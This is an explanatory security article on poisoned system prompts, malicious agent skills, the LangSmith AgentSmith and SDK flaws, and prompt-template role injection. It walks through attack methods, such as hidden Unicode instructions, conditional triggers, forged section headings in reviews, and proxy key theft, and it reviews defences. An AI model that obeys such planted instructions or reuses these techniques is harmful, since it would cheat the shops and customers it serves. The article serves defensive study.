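The definition is very broad. X may contain a single message, so any edit that changes one answer qualifies, including the owner's correction of a wrong returns address. Whether an edit is an attack depends on who made it and why, which the formula does not include.

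Guo and Cai distinguish two aims. Cascading poisoning makes the answers worse, for example by causing a spam filter to pass spam. Holistic poisoning makes the model produce something harmful, such as a link to a fraudulent site for a person who asked for a dentist. Their experiments test only cascading poisoning, in four versions:

1. A brute-force attack gives a plain order, for instance to lower every score by 0.3 or to judge everything more negatively.
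2. An in-context attack puts wrong worked examples in the prompt. If the examples rate cheerful sentences about sunny days as gloomy, the model rates similar sentences the same way.
3. A session-based version of the in-context attack adds a few messages from the attacker at the start of a conversation. The model's replies to these join the history and spread the error to subjects that the examples never mentioned.
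4. A chain-of-thought attack uses examples whose answers are right and whose reasoning is wrong. One shows that 9.8 is greater than 9.7 because 8 is greater than 7. A model that adopts the method will then decide that 7.18 is greater than 7.8.

The chain-of-thought version would be hard for a shop's owner to notice. A worked example in the prompt she copied might count the 30 days for returns from the date of the order, although her policy counts them from delivery. The customer in the example meets the deadline either way, so the answer looks correct. Customers whose parcels arrive late would lose days they are entitled to.

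The tests used five tasks: judging the emotion of a sentence, spotting spam, finding security flaws in code, logical reasoning, and comparing two-digit decimals. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1. To imitate a longer conversation, Guo and Cai put the previous five question-and-answer rounds before each new question.

Brute-force orders were highly effective across all tasks, models and set-ups. When the prompt stated that all assertions were true, the models answered "True" to any assertion. This required no jailbreak, and Guo and Cai suggest that models do not resist a clear order that breaks no rule. The wrong examples worked best on the decimals, where questions differ only in their numbers, and had more effect in longer conversations. The faulty reasoning generally misled GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Large reasoning models often worked out the right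 steps, noticed the conflict with the examples and wavered. The smaller DeepSeek-R1 was mostly unaffected, apparently because it could not follow the faulty method either.

The study grades each combination as highly, partly or not effective but gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often a poisoned prompt fails. The models it tested are at least a year old, but newer ones are not necessarily safer against poisoned system prompts, because training in the instruction hierarchy also makes models follow those prompts more closely.

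Guo and Cai also tried to correct DeepSeek-V3 through the user's message. Asking it to reason step by step did not help. In the arithmetic task, the error disappeared only when the message spelled out the correct steps. In the search for security flaws, the model remained heavily affected even when the message hinted at the possible types of flaw. A support assistant can't rely on users to supply the correct steps, because a customer asking about a chipped lid will not write out the shop's returns calculation.

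A poisoned system prompt reaches every customer because the software sends it with every call to the model. The hostile line is therefore present whenever the model writes a reply or makes a request to the refund or email tool. By comparison, a dishonest customer's message affects her own conversation, and a planted review affects only the conversations that retrieve it. A poisoned prompt doesn't necessarily change every answer, though. In the tests, a plain order affected most user messages, while wrong examples affected only messages that resembled them. An attacker may also want to alter as few answers as possible.

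### How poisoned text stays hidden

An owner who reads a prompt to the end may still not see all of it. Unicode includes invisible characters, and an attacker can write instructions in them. The text box shows a blank or no gap at all, but the characters may survive copying and pasting, and the model may receive them as ordinary tokens. An HTML comment can also hide instructions, because a browser doesn't display it but the file still contains it. Liu, Chen and colleagues searched skills for both methods and found 16 hidden instructions among the 632 flaws, so most attackers had not hidden their instructions. Those who did also tended to disguise their code.

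Another way to hide an instruction is to make it apply only rarely. A line in the shop's prompt might take effect only when an order is worth more than 200 pounds, or after a certain date. The owner could test the assistant with dozens of questions about small orders and see nothing wrong.

Of the 157 malicious skills, 115 did something their descriptions gave no hint of, and conditional triggers made up 18.4 per cent of these undocumented behaviours. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran each suspicious skill in a sealed environment for up to a minute. They later reviewed by hand a sample of 413 that had shown nothing malicious, and 93.2 per cent contained triggers that had not gone off during the run. These triggers may be harmless, but the researchers call 157 a lower bound partly because of them.

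Pham and Le went further and looked for prompts that contain no hostile line. They started from questions that a model answered correctly under an ordinary prompt. Their program, PARASITE, searched for a system prompt that would make the model get one chosen question wrong and answer everything else as usual. In the first stage, GPT-4o-mini repeatedly rewrote the prompt in response to its failures. In the second, the program changed single words, using synonyms or small typing errors, and kept each change that brought the prompt closer to both goals. The search needed only ordinary paid access to the model and cost about two dollars per question.

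One finished prompt, written in slightly odd English, asks only for precise and direct answers. When given this prompt, a DeepSeek model described the Austrian physicist Christian Doppler as German, although the prompt does not mention Doppler or physics.

Pham and Le measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the words of an answer match the correct answer. They tested each prompt on 1,000 unrelated questions and on rewordings of the chosen question that the search had not used.

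| Model | Prompt | Score on the chosen questions | Score on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten | 99.28 | 68.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Poisoned | 52.44 | 71.44 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Handwritten | 99.55 | 69.15 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Poisoned | 69.47 | 61.00 |

On GPT-4o-mini, the poisoned prompt did slightly better on unrelated questions than the unpoisoned one, so a trial run would have made it look like the better prompt. These figures come from ten chosen questions per model. On some smaller open models, the poisoning also lowered scores on unrelated questions by nearly 20 points, which a careful tester might notice.

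Automatic filters, including GPT-5 acting as a judge, flagged fewer than 7 per cent of the PARASITE prompts, but GPT-5 caught about 81 per cent of prompts from a rival method that produces gibberish. A filter for typing errors would also reject many legitimate prompts, since Pham and Le found that the published prompts of real products contain such errors.

They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the poisoned prompts before use. In tests where the search aimed for a particular wrong answer, thorough rewriting reduced the attacker's score on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, only from 73.0 to 64.3. When the same model had to answer in free text, the rewriting cut the model's score on ordinary questions from 41.6 to 22.8.

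It is hard to judge how much this should worry a shop. The tests used single trivia questions in English, which models answer from memory, but a support assistant usually has the product page in its input when it states a pan's diameter. A subtly worded prompt may be too weak to override the page. Pham and Le did not check whether people would notice the strange wording. An attacker who wants refunds would probably find it simpler to write a direct instruction and hide it on the second page.

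### Rule files, skills and chat templates

Developers who work with AI adopt several other kinds of text that attackers can poison, just as they can a copied prompt. These texts differ in which software reads them and what an attacker gains.

A rule file in a software project gives a coding assistant standing instructions, such as which libraries to prefer. The assistant reads it in each session, as a support assistant reads its system prompt. Liu, Chen and colleagues mention backdoors in such configuration files among the known security problems of AI code editors. A poisoned rule file could harm the kitchenware shop indirectly, by causing the agency's coding assistant to leave out the check on the refund tool's 50-pound limit. The fault would then be in the shop's code, whatever the shop's prompt said.

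A model that people download and run themselves comes with a chat template, a small piece of code, often inside the model file, that joins the messages and inserts the role markers before each call. Someone who alters the template can add a sentence to the system message every time, or only when the customer's message contains a certain word. The shop's stored prompt and the customer's message would both look normal, because the change happens after the software has assembled them. This risk applies only to companies that run a downloaded model or hire a service that does. A shop that calls a large provider's model depends on that provider's template.

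The evidence is richest for skills, partly because public registries let researchers count them. One skill in Liu, Chen and colleagues' collection offered to handle email and secretly copied every message to an attacker. Another was a calculator that gave an outsider control of the user's computer. About 70 per cent of the malicious skills downloaded and ran outside code without trying to override the agent's instructions, mostly to steal passwords and access keys. About 10 per cent tried to override the instructions without running outside code. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from the registry ClawHub. Some had scripts that rewrote the agent's prompt, but the paper classes most of the sample as familiar supply-chain abuse in a new setting.

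Estimates of how common such skills are differ by a factor of several hundred. The 157 that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed make up 0.16 per cent of their collection. The detector in *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills, and two reviewers confirmed 400 of those. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports 82 disguised malicious skills among 134,934, although people checked only a sample of those its detector flagged. According to *Context Matters* (2026), the marketplaces' own scanners label 6 per cent of skills on SkillsDirectory and 46.8 per cent on ClawHub as suspicious, though false alarms may explain the high figures.

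False alarms probably explain most of the gap, but ClawHub has also had a real problem. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's finding that attackers had planted more than 800 malicious skills there, about a fifth of the registry. Such waves come from very few people. A single actor who imitated well-known brands produced 54.1 per cent of Liu, Chen and colleagues' malicious skills, and *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) describes attackers who republish the same skill under new names. An average over all skills is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a developer who searches for a familiar brand during such a wave. Scanning by the registry only partly reduces this risk, since 262 of the malicious skills in *MalSkills* came from three registries that have security checks.

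None of these counts covers system prompts in public libraries. The closest figure is for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and share. Liu, Chen and colleagues cite a survey that found policy violations in 2,051 of 755,297 custom GPTs, but those could include GPTs that openly produce harmful content, which few people would mistake for support prompts.

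### Settings packed with the prompt

A setting takes effect without the model, whereas a poisoned instruction can do harm only if it influences the model. Two cases show how, both involving LangSmith, LangChain's platform for building and testing applications on language models. LangSmith includes a public Prompt Hub where users share prompts and ready-made agents.

The security company Noma Security found the earlier flaw and named it AgentSmith. The Hacker News, a security news site, gives its severity as 8.8 out of 10 and describes the attack in stages:

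1. The attacker creates an agent on LangSmith. With a feature called Proxy Provider, he sets the address of the model to a server that he controls. The feature exists so that developers can test a prompt on any model that accepts requests in OpenAI's format.
2. He shares the agent on the public hub.
3. A user finds it, clicks "Try It" and types a message. LangSmith sends the message to the attacker's server, along with any files that the user uploads and possibly the user's OpenAI API key, the secret code that identifies a paying customer.
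4. The server keeps a copy and can pass the request on to a real model, so the user sees a normal reply.

With the key, the attacker could run up bills in the victim's name or access data in the victim's OpenAI account. Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data* adds that the attacker could alter the model's replies on their way back. A user who copied the agent into a company's own workspace would copy the address too, and the leak would continue. Reading the prompt would not have revealed the problem, because its wording could be harmless.

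Noma reported the flaw on 29 October 2024, and LangChain deployed a fix on 6 November. Since then, users have seen a warning when they try to copy an agent with a custom proxy, and such agents' description pages have carried a permanent banner. The flaw became public in June 2025.

BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data* cites LangChain's statement that the flaw affected only public sharing on the Prompt Hub, not its core platform, private agents or enterprise deployments. LangChain said the only people at risk were those who chose to interact with malicious public prompts, "representing a small subset of our user base". Neither LangChain nor Noma found evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

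LangChain's account and Noma's warning about company workspaces are compatible, because the flaw was in public sharing but a copied agent could carry its effects into a private workspace. The lack of evidence is moderately reassuring, since LangChain could presumably check which shared agents had custom proxies, though victims would have seen nothing unusual. In *Vulnerability in Public Repository Could Enable Hijacked LLM Responses* (Alger, 2025), Thomas Richards of the security company Black Duck advised anyone who had used a malicious proxy to replace their keys and check their logs.

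The later case concerns programs that fetch prompts from the hub automatically. OSV's *CVE-2026-45134*, an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, is dated 27 May 2026 and lists a severity of 7.1. LangSmith's SDK, the code library that developers' programs use to access the platform, has functions that pull a prompt by name. These functions return a manifest, a structured file that can contain much more than the prompt's wording. It may specify a model, a server address and extra information to send with each request, or describe whole LangChain objects, the components from which such programs are built.

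The SDK deserialised this file, turning the stored description back into live objects inside the developer's program. If a stranger had written the manifest, they had also chosen the settings of those objects. Earlier versions of the SDK treated a stranger's prompts the same as the company's own.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026), a fuller advisory on the same flaw, lists three conditions that must all hold before an application is at risk. The application pulls a public prompt by its owner and name, an untrusted or compromised account has published or changed that prompt, and the application uses it without checking the contents. In the worst realistic case, which resembles AgentSmith, a manifest with the attacker's server address redirects the application's traffic, which may include the system prompt, retrieved text and the provider's access keys. For a support assistant, that traffic would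 include customers' messages and order details. Two optional settings increase the danger. One lets the manifest create a wider range of objects, and the other lets it read environment variables, where programs often keep passwords.

LangChain fixed the flaw in version 0.8.0 of the Python SDK and version 0.6.0 of the JavaScript and TypeScript SDK. It also fixed its main `langchain` package in version 0.3.30, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2555* (2026). The SDK now refuses to pull public prompts unless the developer sets `dangerously_pull_public_prompt`. The advisory recommends setting this option only after reviewing the prompt's contents, "not merely the publishing account".

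This is a stronger remedy than the AgentSmith banner, because developers are now safe from strangers' prompts by default. But once a developer turns the option on, it stays on in their code, and the program will accept the publisher's next edit without another review unless it requests a fixed version. The remedy also does not apply to prompts from the company's own workspace, which an attacker could alter with a stolen key or a colleague's account. OSV advises companies to treat every prompt as "executable configuration" and review it as they would code.

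The kitchenware shop is safe from this harm because its owner pasted only the plain text, without any settings that came with it. If an agency had built her assistant using a hub, it might have imported both the text and the settings.

### Prompt injection or supply-chain compromise?

Security researchers disagree about whether a poisoned system prompt is prompt injection or a supply-chain compromise, which is an attack through a component the victim gets from outside.

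Guo and Cai call prompt poisoning a new attack, distinct from prompt injection because it persists. They argue that an injected message affects the replies to that message or similar ones, while a poisoned prompt may affect every reply. But persistence doesn't clearly separate the two, because an injection planted in a review also persists. Pham and Le call their attack a supply chain attack, and Eric Schwake of Salt Security used the same term for AgentSmith in Alger's article. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) also applies it to third-party skills and to a compromised chatbot kit on a retailer's website. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) argues that earlier research on both supply chains and indirect injection overlooked skills that lead an agent to run malicious code.

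The argument for classing a poisoned prompt as prompt injection relies mostly on broad definitions such as OWASP's, which would cover a hostile line on a page nobody read. OSV lists prompt injection among the possible effects of CVE-2026-45134. Willison's test and the formal definition by Liu, Jia and colleagues are narrower, and both exclude the poisoned prompt.

What happens inside the model seems a better guide than any of these definitions. Prompt injection works because the model mistakes data for an instruction. A poisoned system prompt would work even on a model that never made this mistake, because the shop's software presents it as the shop's own instructions. With executable settings, the model's behaviour is irrelevant. The supply-chain label therefore fits poisoned system prompts and executable settings better.

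The label affects what a company does about the problem. If the shop's owner treats the risk as prompt injection, she may buy a filter for customers' messages, which would never examine her system prompt. She may also choose a model with a strong instruction hierarchy, which would not help either. If she treats it as a supply-chain risk, she would ask who wrote the prompt, which version she has and who read it before it went live. The hub's operator would then share the responsibility, as LangChain accepted when it changed the default. However, the supply-chain label may lead a technical team to rely on its dependency scanner, which searches for known packages and dangerous code and will find neither in a two-page prompt written in ordinary English.

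AgentSmith never received a CVE number, the identifier that most vulnerability databases use, so counts based on those numbers miss it however it is classified.

Both labels apply only when an attacker tampers with the prompt or its settings. A shop can also become easier to attack by copying a template whose honest author put the customer's message in the wrong place.

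## How a prompt template turns customers' text into instructions

Suppose the stranger who wrote the kitchenware shop's prompt was honest. The second page, which the owner has not read, ends with two slots, one for product reviews and one for the customer's message. The author may have written it for a program that sent the model a single block of text. The reviews and the message had to go somewhere in that block, and the end was a sensible place. The owner pastes both pages into the system prompt, and her chatbot software fills the slots on every call. Shortened to a few lines, the template reads:

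```
You are the friendly assistant of a kitchenware shop.

SHOP RULES
Offer a refund only when an item arrived damaged.

PRODUCT REVIEWS
{{reviews}}

CUSTOMER'S MESSAGE
{{message}}
```

Double braces mark the slots. When the customer with the chipped lid writes in, the software replaces each slot with text:

| Text after filling | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| You are the friendly assistant of a kitchenware shop. SHOP RULES Offer a refund only when an item arrived damaged. PRODUCT REVIEWS | Developer (the template's author) |
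| Heavy but worth it. Mine chipped after a month, so keep it away from the tap. | Reviewer |
| CUSTOMER'S MESSAGE | Developer |
| My casserole dish arrived with a chipped lid. The order number is 20417. What can you do? | Customer |

The model receives only the left-hand column, as one run of characters. A reviewer could end his review with the line SHOP RULES and a rule of his own, and nothing in the finished text would distinguish his identical heading from the developer's. Joining strings in this way also exposes databases to SQL injection, and the problem occurs even if everything the developer wrote is sensible.

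### One message, the system prompt or separate roles

A program can deliver the same words to the model in three ways:

- Everything in one message: the program fills the template and sends the whole text under the user role. The shop's rules and the customer's words then have equal standing.
- Customer text in the system prompt: the program fills the slots inside the system message, as the owner's software does. The customer and the reviewer now write under the role that the model's training ranks highest.
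- Each source in its own role: the system message contains only the developer's text, the customer's words go in a user message, and the reviews arrive as a tool result.

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* warns developers against putting untrusted text in a developer message. Developer messages rank above user messages, so this gives an attacker "the highest degree of control". The guide recommends passing such text through user messages instead, which it says limits the attacker's influence but doesn't remove the risk. The problem also occurs in commercial software, where Kaya and colleagues found chatbot plugins that put retrieved reviews under the system role.

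In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) found that the lowest role was not the safest place for a stranger's text, contrary to what they had expected. They tested models that judge other models' work, not support assistants. In the clearest of their three tasks, the judge decided whether an answer to a school maths problem was correct, and the attacker had to get a text with no solution in it marked as correct.

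A second model wrote the attack text, learned how often it had worked on 20 questions, and revised it for seven rounds. Gros and Gleave ran this search 18 times against each arrangement and tried the best text from each run on 60 new questions. They compared five arrangements: everything in one user message, the judge's instructions in the system message with the answer in the user message, the answer inside a made-up tool result, and the last two again with a warning that the answer might be manipulative. These are the average success rates, in per cent:

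| Model | One user message | System and user | System and user, with warning | Tool result | Tool result, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 43 | 2 | 60 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 75 | 65 | 97 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 | 66 | 36 | 91 | 28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 | 57 | 52 | 91 | 85 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48 | 26 | 34 | 53 | 15 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 50 | 52 | 36 | 80 | 68 |
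| Qwen3 8B | 89 | 91 | 81 | 100 | 99 |

Moving the instructions into the system message clearly lowered the rate only for Gemma. Putting the answer in a tool result raised the rate for every model, although some of the differences for Gemma and GPT-5.4 were within the margin of error. Across all three tasks, Gros and Gleave compared arrangements with and without a tool result 60 times. The arrangement with a tool result did worse in 29 comparisons and better in one, and the other 30 were inconclusive.

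They suspect that models learn to trust tool results because tools in the training data mostly supply facts. Many of the successful texts claimed that a checker had already approved the answer, which is more believable from a tool than from a user. A review that imitates a note from the shop's order system might be more effective for the same reason. The size of the effect may differ for a support assistant, though, because it mostly uses a review as background, while a judge gives a verdict on the untrusted text itself.

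Gros and Gleave never put the untrusted text in the system message, so their results don't support the shop's template. Separate roles are still better, because the model can only use a ranking of sources if the software labels each source. But rearranging the text alone probably won't help much, at least on models like these.

### Escaping, and where it fits

Web programmers have a reliable remedy for text that contains characters a browser would misread. A browser reads a page as HTML, in which angle brackets mark tags, so a visitor who types a tag into a review form could add a working script to the shop's page. The shop's website prevents this by escaping the review, which means replacing each angle bracket with a short code that the browser displays as a bracket but does not treat as the start of a tag.

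Handlebars, a widely used template language, automatically escapes values in double braces and inserts values in triple braces unchanged. Its designers made it for web pages, but developers now also use it to build prompts.

Escaping works only if a later program, such as a browser, looks for particular characters and the escaping covers all of them. A prompt may reach the model without passing through such a program.

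In Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for building applications on language models, it does. Developers can write a template with message tags that name a role, and a parser turns each tagged part into a separate message. Microsoft's *Protecting against Prompt Injection Attacks in Chat Prompts* (2024) shows how this went wrong. A customer could type a closing tag followed by an opening tag for a system message, and the parser would create a system message out of the customer's words. Since the change that the post describes, the process runs as follows:

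1. The software escapes everything it inserts into a slot.
2. The parser splits the template into messages and finds only the developer's tags, because the customer's brackets have become codes.
3. The software turns the codes back into brackets and sends the customer's text, exactly as typed, inside one user message.

Escaping protects the boundary completely here, because the parser looks for tags and escaping removes all of them from the customer's text. The model still reads that text in step 3 and may obey it, but the text is assigned the right role.

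The protection has to match the markers that the parser uses to separate messages. Semantic Kernel also accepts templates in the Liquid template language, where a line starting with the role's name and a colon begins a new message. HTML escaping doesn't change colons, so a change recorded on GitHub replaces every colon in the inserted text with a code and restores it after the parser splits the prompt into messages.

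According to Microsoft's *Encoding Changes for Template Arguments in Semantic Kernel* (2025), earlier versions of the toolkit escaped plain strings but not structured values, such as a customer record with first and last names. A customer who typed a message tag as her surname could therefore have bypassed the escaping. The toolkit now stops with an error when it receives such a record, and the developer has to escape each field by hand. Developers can also turn the protection off for a single slot or for all of them.

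An owner who copies a template can't tell from the braces whether it will escape her customers' text. Pydantic's *Template Reference* describes a prompt manager that uses the Handlebars grammar with escaping switched off, so double and triple braces do the same thing. LangChain's *How do I prevent HTML tags from being escaped in prompts* recommends triple braces when escaping garbles the HTML in a developer's tests. That advice is reasonable for such tests, but a developer who copies the triple braces into a slot for customers' messages also turns off escaping there.

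### The Handlebars study

Many applications fill the template and send the result to the model as a single text, with role markers typed into it and no parser in between. Rashidi (2026) measured the effect of HTML escaping in that case in a June preprint, *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*.

Rashidi studied role injection, in which the attacker types the same markers that the template uses, so that the attacker's text appears to begin a new section with more authority. He wrote a template and an attack for each of seven families of marker: Markdown headings, the older labels "Human:" and "Assistant:", Meta's Llama 2 format, Meta's Llama 3 format, OpenAI's ChatML format, XML tags, and a control with no markers.

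In his first test, which used no model, he passed each attack through Handlebars and counted how many kinds of marker came out unchanged. None of the ChatML, Llama 3 or XML markers survived, because they all contain angle brackets, which Handlebars replaces. Markdown headings and "Human:" labels contain none of the characters it replaces, so they all survived, and for them it makes no difference whether the developer types two braces or three. Llama 2 mixes angle and square brackets, and two of its six kinds of marker survived.

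This part of the study is exact and doesn't depend on how any model behaves. A copied support prompt is likely to be organised under Markdown headings, as prompts in public libraries often are, and HTML escaping gives such a prompt no protection.

For the second test, which used real models, Rashidi wrote 16 scenarios in eight kinds of application, two of them in customer support. In each one, the developer's instructions contained a secret and forbade the model to reveal it, and a single slot held the untrusted text. One attack, the task hijack, told the model to drop its job and print a meaningless code word. The other told it to reveal the secret. He ran every combination three times on four models, with the untrusted text both raw and escaped. No model printed the code word or the secret in any of the 5,760 trials, some of which included no attack.

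Attack success rates, in per cent:

| Model | Task hijack, raw | Task hijack, escaped | Secret revealed, raw | Secret revealed, escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97 | 91 | 33 | 29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68 | 54 | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96 | 94 | 35 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Escaping the braces made a statistically significant difference only to the task hijack, and only on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. The choice of model mattered far more. Newer models were not necessarily safer, since GPT-4.1 mini was about as easy to hijack as GPT-3.5 Turbo and easier than GPT-4o mini.

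The results for GPT-4o mini, broken down by family, show where the effect comes from:

| Marker family | Markers that survive escaping | Task hijack, raw | Task hijack, escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No markers (control) | – | 88 | 90 |
| Markdown headings | all | 88 | 88 |
| "Human:" labels | all | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 2 | a third | 33 | 0 |
| ChatML | none | 15 | 10 |
| Llama 3 | none | 56 | 12 |
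| XML tags | none | 94 | 75 |

The attack success rate fell only where escaping had damaged the markers. Even there it did not always fall much, because escaping changes the brackets but leaves the attacker's sentence readable. With XML tags, GPT-4o mini still followed the attacker's instruction three times out of four.

Escaping can only help with a model that obeys an order with a forged marker but would ignore the same order without one. In the control, GPT-3.5 Turbo obeyed the order without a marker 96 per cent of the time, so forging one would gain an attacker little. Almost all of the overall improvement came from the Llama 2 family, where the rate fell from 88 to 52 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 ignored the order in every form, so escaping could not improve its result. GPT-4o mini falls between these extremes, so the effect is easiest to see there.

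In the table, GPT-4o mini obeyed the bare order in 88 per cent of trials but the order with forged ChatML markers in only 15 per cent, although forged authority should help the attacker. Rashidi thinks the model did not treat ChatML markers inside a message as authoritative. But the developer's instructions in those trials also stood between ChatML markers, which may have helped the model recognise the real ones. The study can't separate the two explanations because the template and the attack changed together from family to family. The comparison between raw and escaped slots within a family is sounder, because only the braces differ.

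Each family has only 16 scenarios, and the three runs used identical prompts, so they are closer to one repeated measurement than to three independent ones. Rashidi acknowledges that this makes his significance test somewhat too generous, and he claims no significance for single families. The models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and printing a code word is a much milder failure than paying out a refund.

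The most important limit is that Rashidi sent each finished prompt as one user message, and the provider's software treated the forged markers as ordinary text. A company that runs a downloaded model may use software that converts typed markers into real special tokens, in which case a surviving marker would change the role. Rashidi therefore regards his figures as a lower bound for such systems. His figures may be too high for an assistant that keeps the developer's instructions in a real system message, because his trials gave those instructions no higher rank than the attack.

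Rashidi also says that Handlebars is the default template format in Semantic Kernel and that the toolkit flattens its templates into a single message, as he did. Microsoft's documents do not support these claims. *Enhanced templating in Semantic Kernel for Python* (2024) lists the toolkit's own format as the default and Handlebars as an option, and templates with message tags go through the parser instead of reaching the model as one text. His results apply best to custom programs that fill a template and send it as one message, which small shops and the agencies that serve them may well run.

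### When the template itself runs code

Template injection, in the older sense of the term, happens while the server fills in the template, before any text reaches a model. Template languages can do more than fill slots. Jinja2, a popular choice among Python programmers, has loops and conditions and can call functions. Python's f-strings can read an object's attributes, so a slot meant to show a customer's name could also read data stored elsewhere in the program.

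The danger depends on who writes the template, because the template engine evaluates expressions in the template but not in the values it inserts, such as a customer's message. A stranger who writes the template can therefore choose what the engine evaluates. A customer can do the same if a careless programmer joins the customer's message to the template before the engine runs. A stranger wrote the kitchenware shop's template, so this is another way an outside prompt can do harm if the chatbot software passes it through such an engine.

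Recent flaws in prompt-template libraries fall into two groups. In the milder group, a template can expose data it should not. *CVE-2025-65106*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes such a flaw in LangChain versions up to 0.3.79 and from 1.0.0 to 1.0.6. Applications that accepted template strings from untrusted people let those people access the internals of Python objects. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-65106* lists configuration data and environment variables among the information this could expose.

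LangChain's checks still had gaps in 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-40087* (2026) reports that dictionary and image templates skipped the check on attribute access. The check also missed expressions nested inside a slot's formatting instructions. LangChain fixed both problems in versions 0.3.84 and 1.2.28. The entry rates the severity at 5.3 out of 10.

In the more serious group, a template can run code on the server. Several libraries rendered templates with the ordinary Jinja2 engine, which does not confine them:

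- Banks, a library for generating prompts, was open to this before version 2.4.2, according to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-44209*, which gives a severity of 7.5.
- The library ai-prompter had the same weakness up to version 0.3.2. The security company Aikido reports that version 0.4.0 uses Jinja2's sandbox, a restricted engine that blocks the usual routes from a template to the rest of the program.
- The toolkit datapizza-ai had a similar flaw in its chat template, and its vendor did not respond to the report. OSV's *CVE-2026-2969* (2026) gives a severity of 7.2 but notes that the attacker needs a highly privileged account.

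The case closest to the shop's involves Prompty, a file format for prompts. SecureLayer7's *@prompty/core Server-Side Template Injection to Remote Code Execution* describes a flaw in its TypeScript version, which passed the body of a prompt file to Nunjucks, a template engine, without sandboxing it. A developer who downloaded a malicious file from a community repository and rendered it would have run the attacker's code. Reading only the first page of the file would not have protected the developer. A safer model would not have helped either, because the code runs before the model is involved.

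Sandboxing removes most of this danger, although programmers can undermine it. SecureLayer7's *mcp-contextforge-gateway Server-Side Template Injection (SSTI) leading to RCE* describes a server program that stores prompt templates for other software. The fix added the Jinja2 sandbox and a check for dangerous patterns before a template is saved. The programmers also had to close a fallback that could render a template with a less restricted method after the sandbox rejected it.

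Code in a template is easier to find than a hostile English sentence because it must follow the template language's syntax. A scanner can search for expressions, and a chatbot plugin that needs only named slots can reject any template that contains other expressions.

### Delimiters, data tags and reminders

Prompt writers who know that a slot will hold untrusted text often mark that text by hand. In a benchmark paper that formally defines prompt injection, Liu and colleagues describe the usual delimiters, which are three quotation marks on either side of the data, XML tags, or a random sequence of characters. They also describe the "sandwich", in which the application repeats its instruction after the data so that the real task comes last.

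*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) measured how much such marking adds. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, defensive instructions in the system prompt made almost no difference by themselves, while special delimiters around the document cut the attack success rate by about half. Datamarking, which puts a chosen character between the words throughout the document, cut it from about 50 per cent to below 3, and from 40 per cent to zero on Text-003, an older model. The paper found encoding the whole document, for example in Base64, even more promising, but the model has to be capable enough to decode the text reliably.

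Datamarking probably works better than delimiters because it also marks a hostile sentence in the middle of the document, whereas delimiters mark only the start and end. Both methods depend on the model interpreting the marks correctly.

The paper warns that an attacker who learns the system prompt can type the delimiters himself. At the kitchenware shop, he can look them up because the prompt is in a public library. Chen and colleagues, who built StruQ, found that copying the application's exact delimiters was the most effective strategy of this type. Software can delete exact copies from the customer's text, but the attacker can still try a near copy, such as a heading with one hash sign instead of three.

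Some delimiters work better than others. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) started with 100 delimiters and attacked them with variants of 20 strong injections. It discarded every delimiter that let more than 20 per cent of the attacks succeed, then tested 84 refined ones. Long delimiters made of repeated symbols, with explicit beginning and end labels, gave the best protection. A program could also pick a new delimiter for each call, so copying an old one would be useless. An attacker could still write an order between the delimiters, and the model might obey it.

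Structured data has its own delimiters. The order tool might return JSON, which uses quotation marks and brackets to separate fields, and one field might be the delivery note that the customer typed. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) studies attackers who put characters that look like delimiters into such a field, so that the model takes part of the note for a separate record. A false fact in the injected text may be enough, even without an instruction. The attack is easier against agents that read web pages, because real web agents do not escape page tags, so an attacker can insert a complete fake button.

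The paper tests a defence that strips quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields. A shop could do this to delivery notes with little harm, but doing it to pan descriptions could remove the quotation marks that stand for inches.

Reminders such as "treat this as data" have a mixed record. In Gros and Gleave's maths task, a warning in the system message cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 from 43 to 2 per cent, but only from 57 to 52 against Claude Haiku 4.5. When the untrusted text arrived as a tool result, the same kind of warning did not help GPT-5.4. In another task, in which the judge gave marks out of ten, the rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 80 per cent without the warning and 89 per cent with it. A reminder adds only one sentence to the prompt and is worth including, but the shop has to measure its effect on the model it uses.

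Delimiters, escaping and reminders work best against text that looks like an attack. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* found that attacks succeeded more often the more the model mistook the injected text for its own reasoning, and that wording alone could cause the mistake. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks in real use increasingly resemble the social engineering that fraudsters use on people. For example, deleting markers and escaping characters would not change a review claiming that the shop has already agreed to refund everyone with a chipped lid.

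## What a study of 10,000 chatbot websites found

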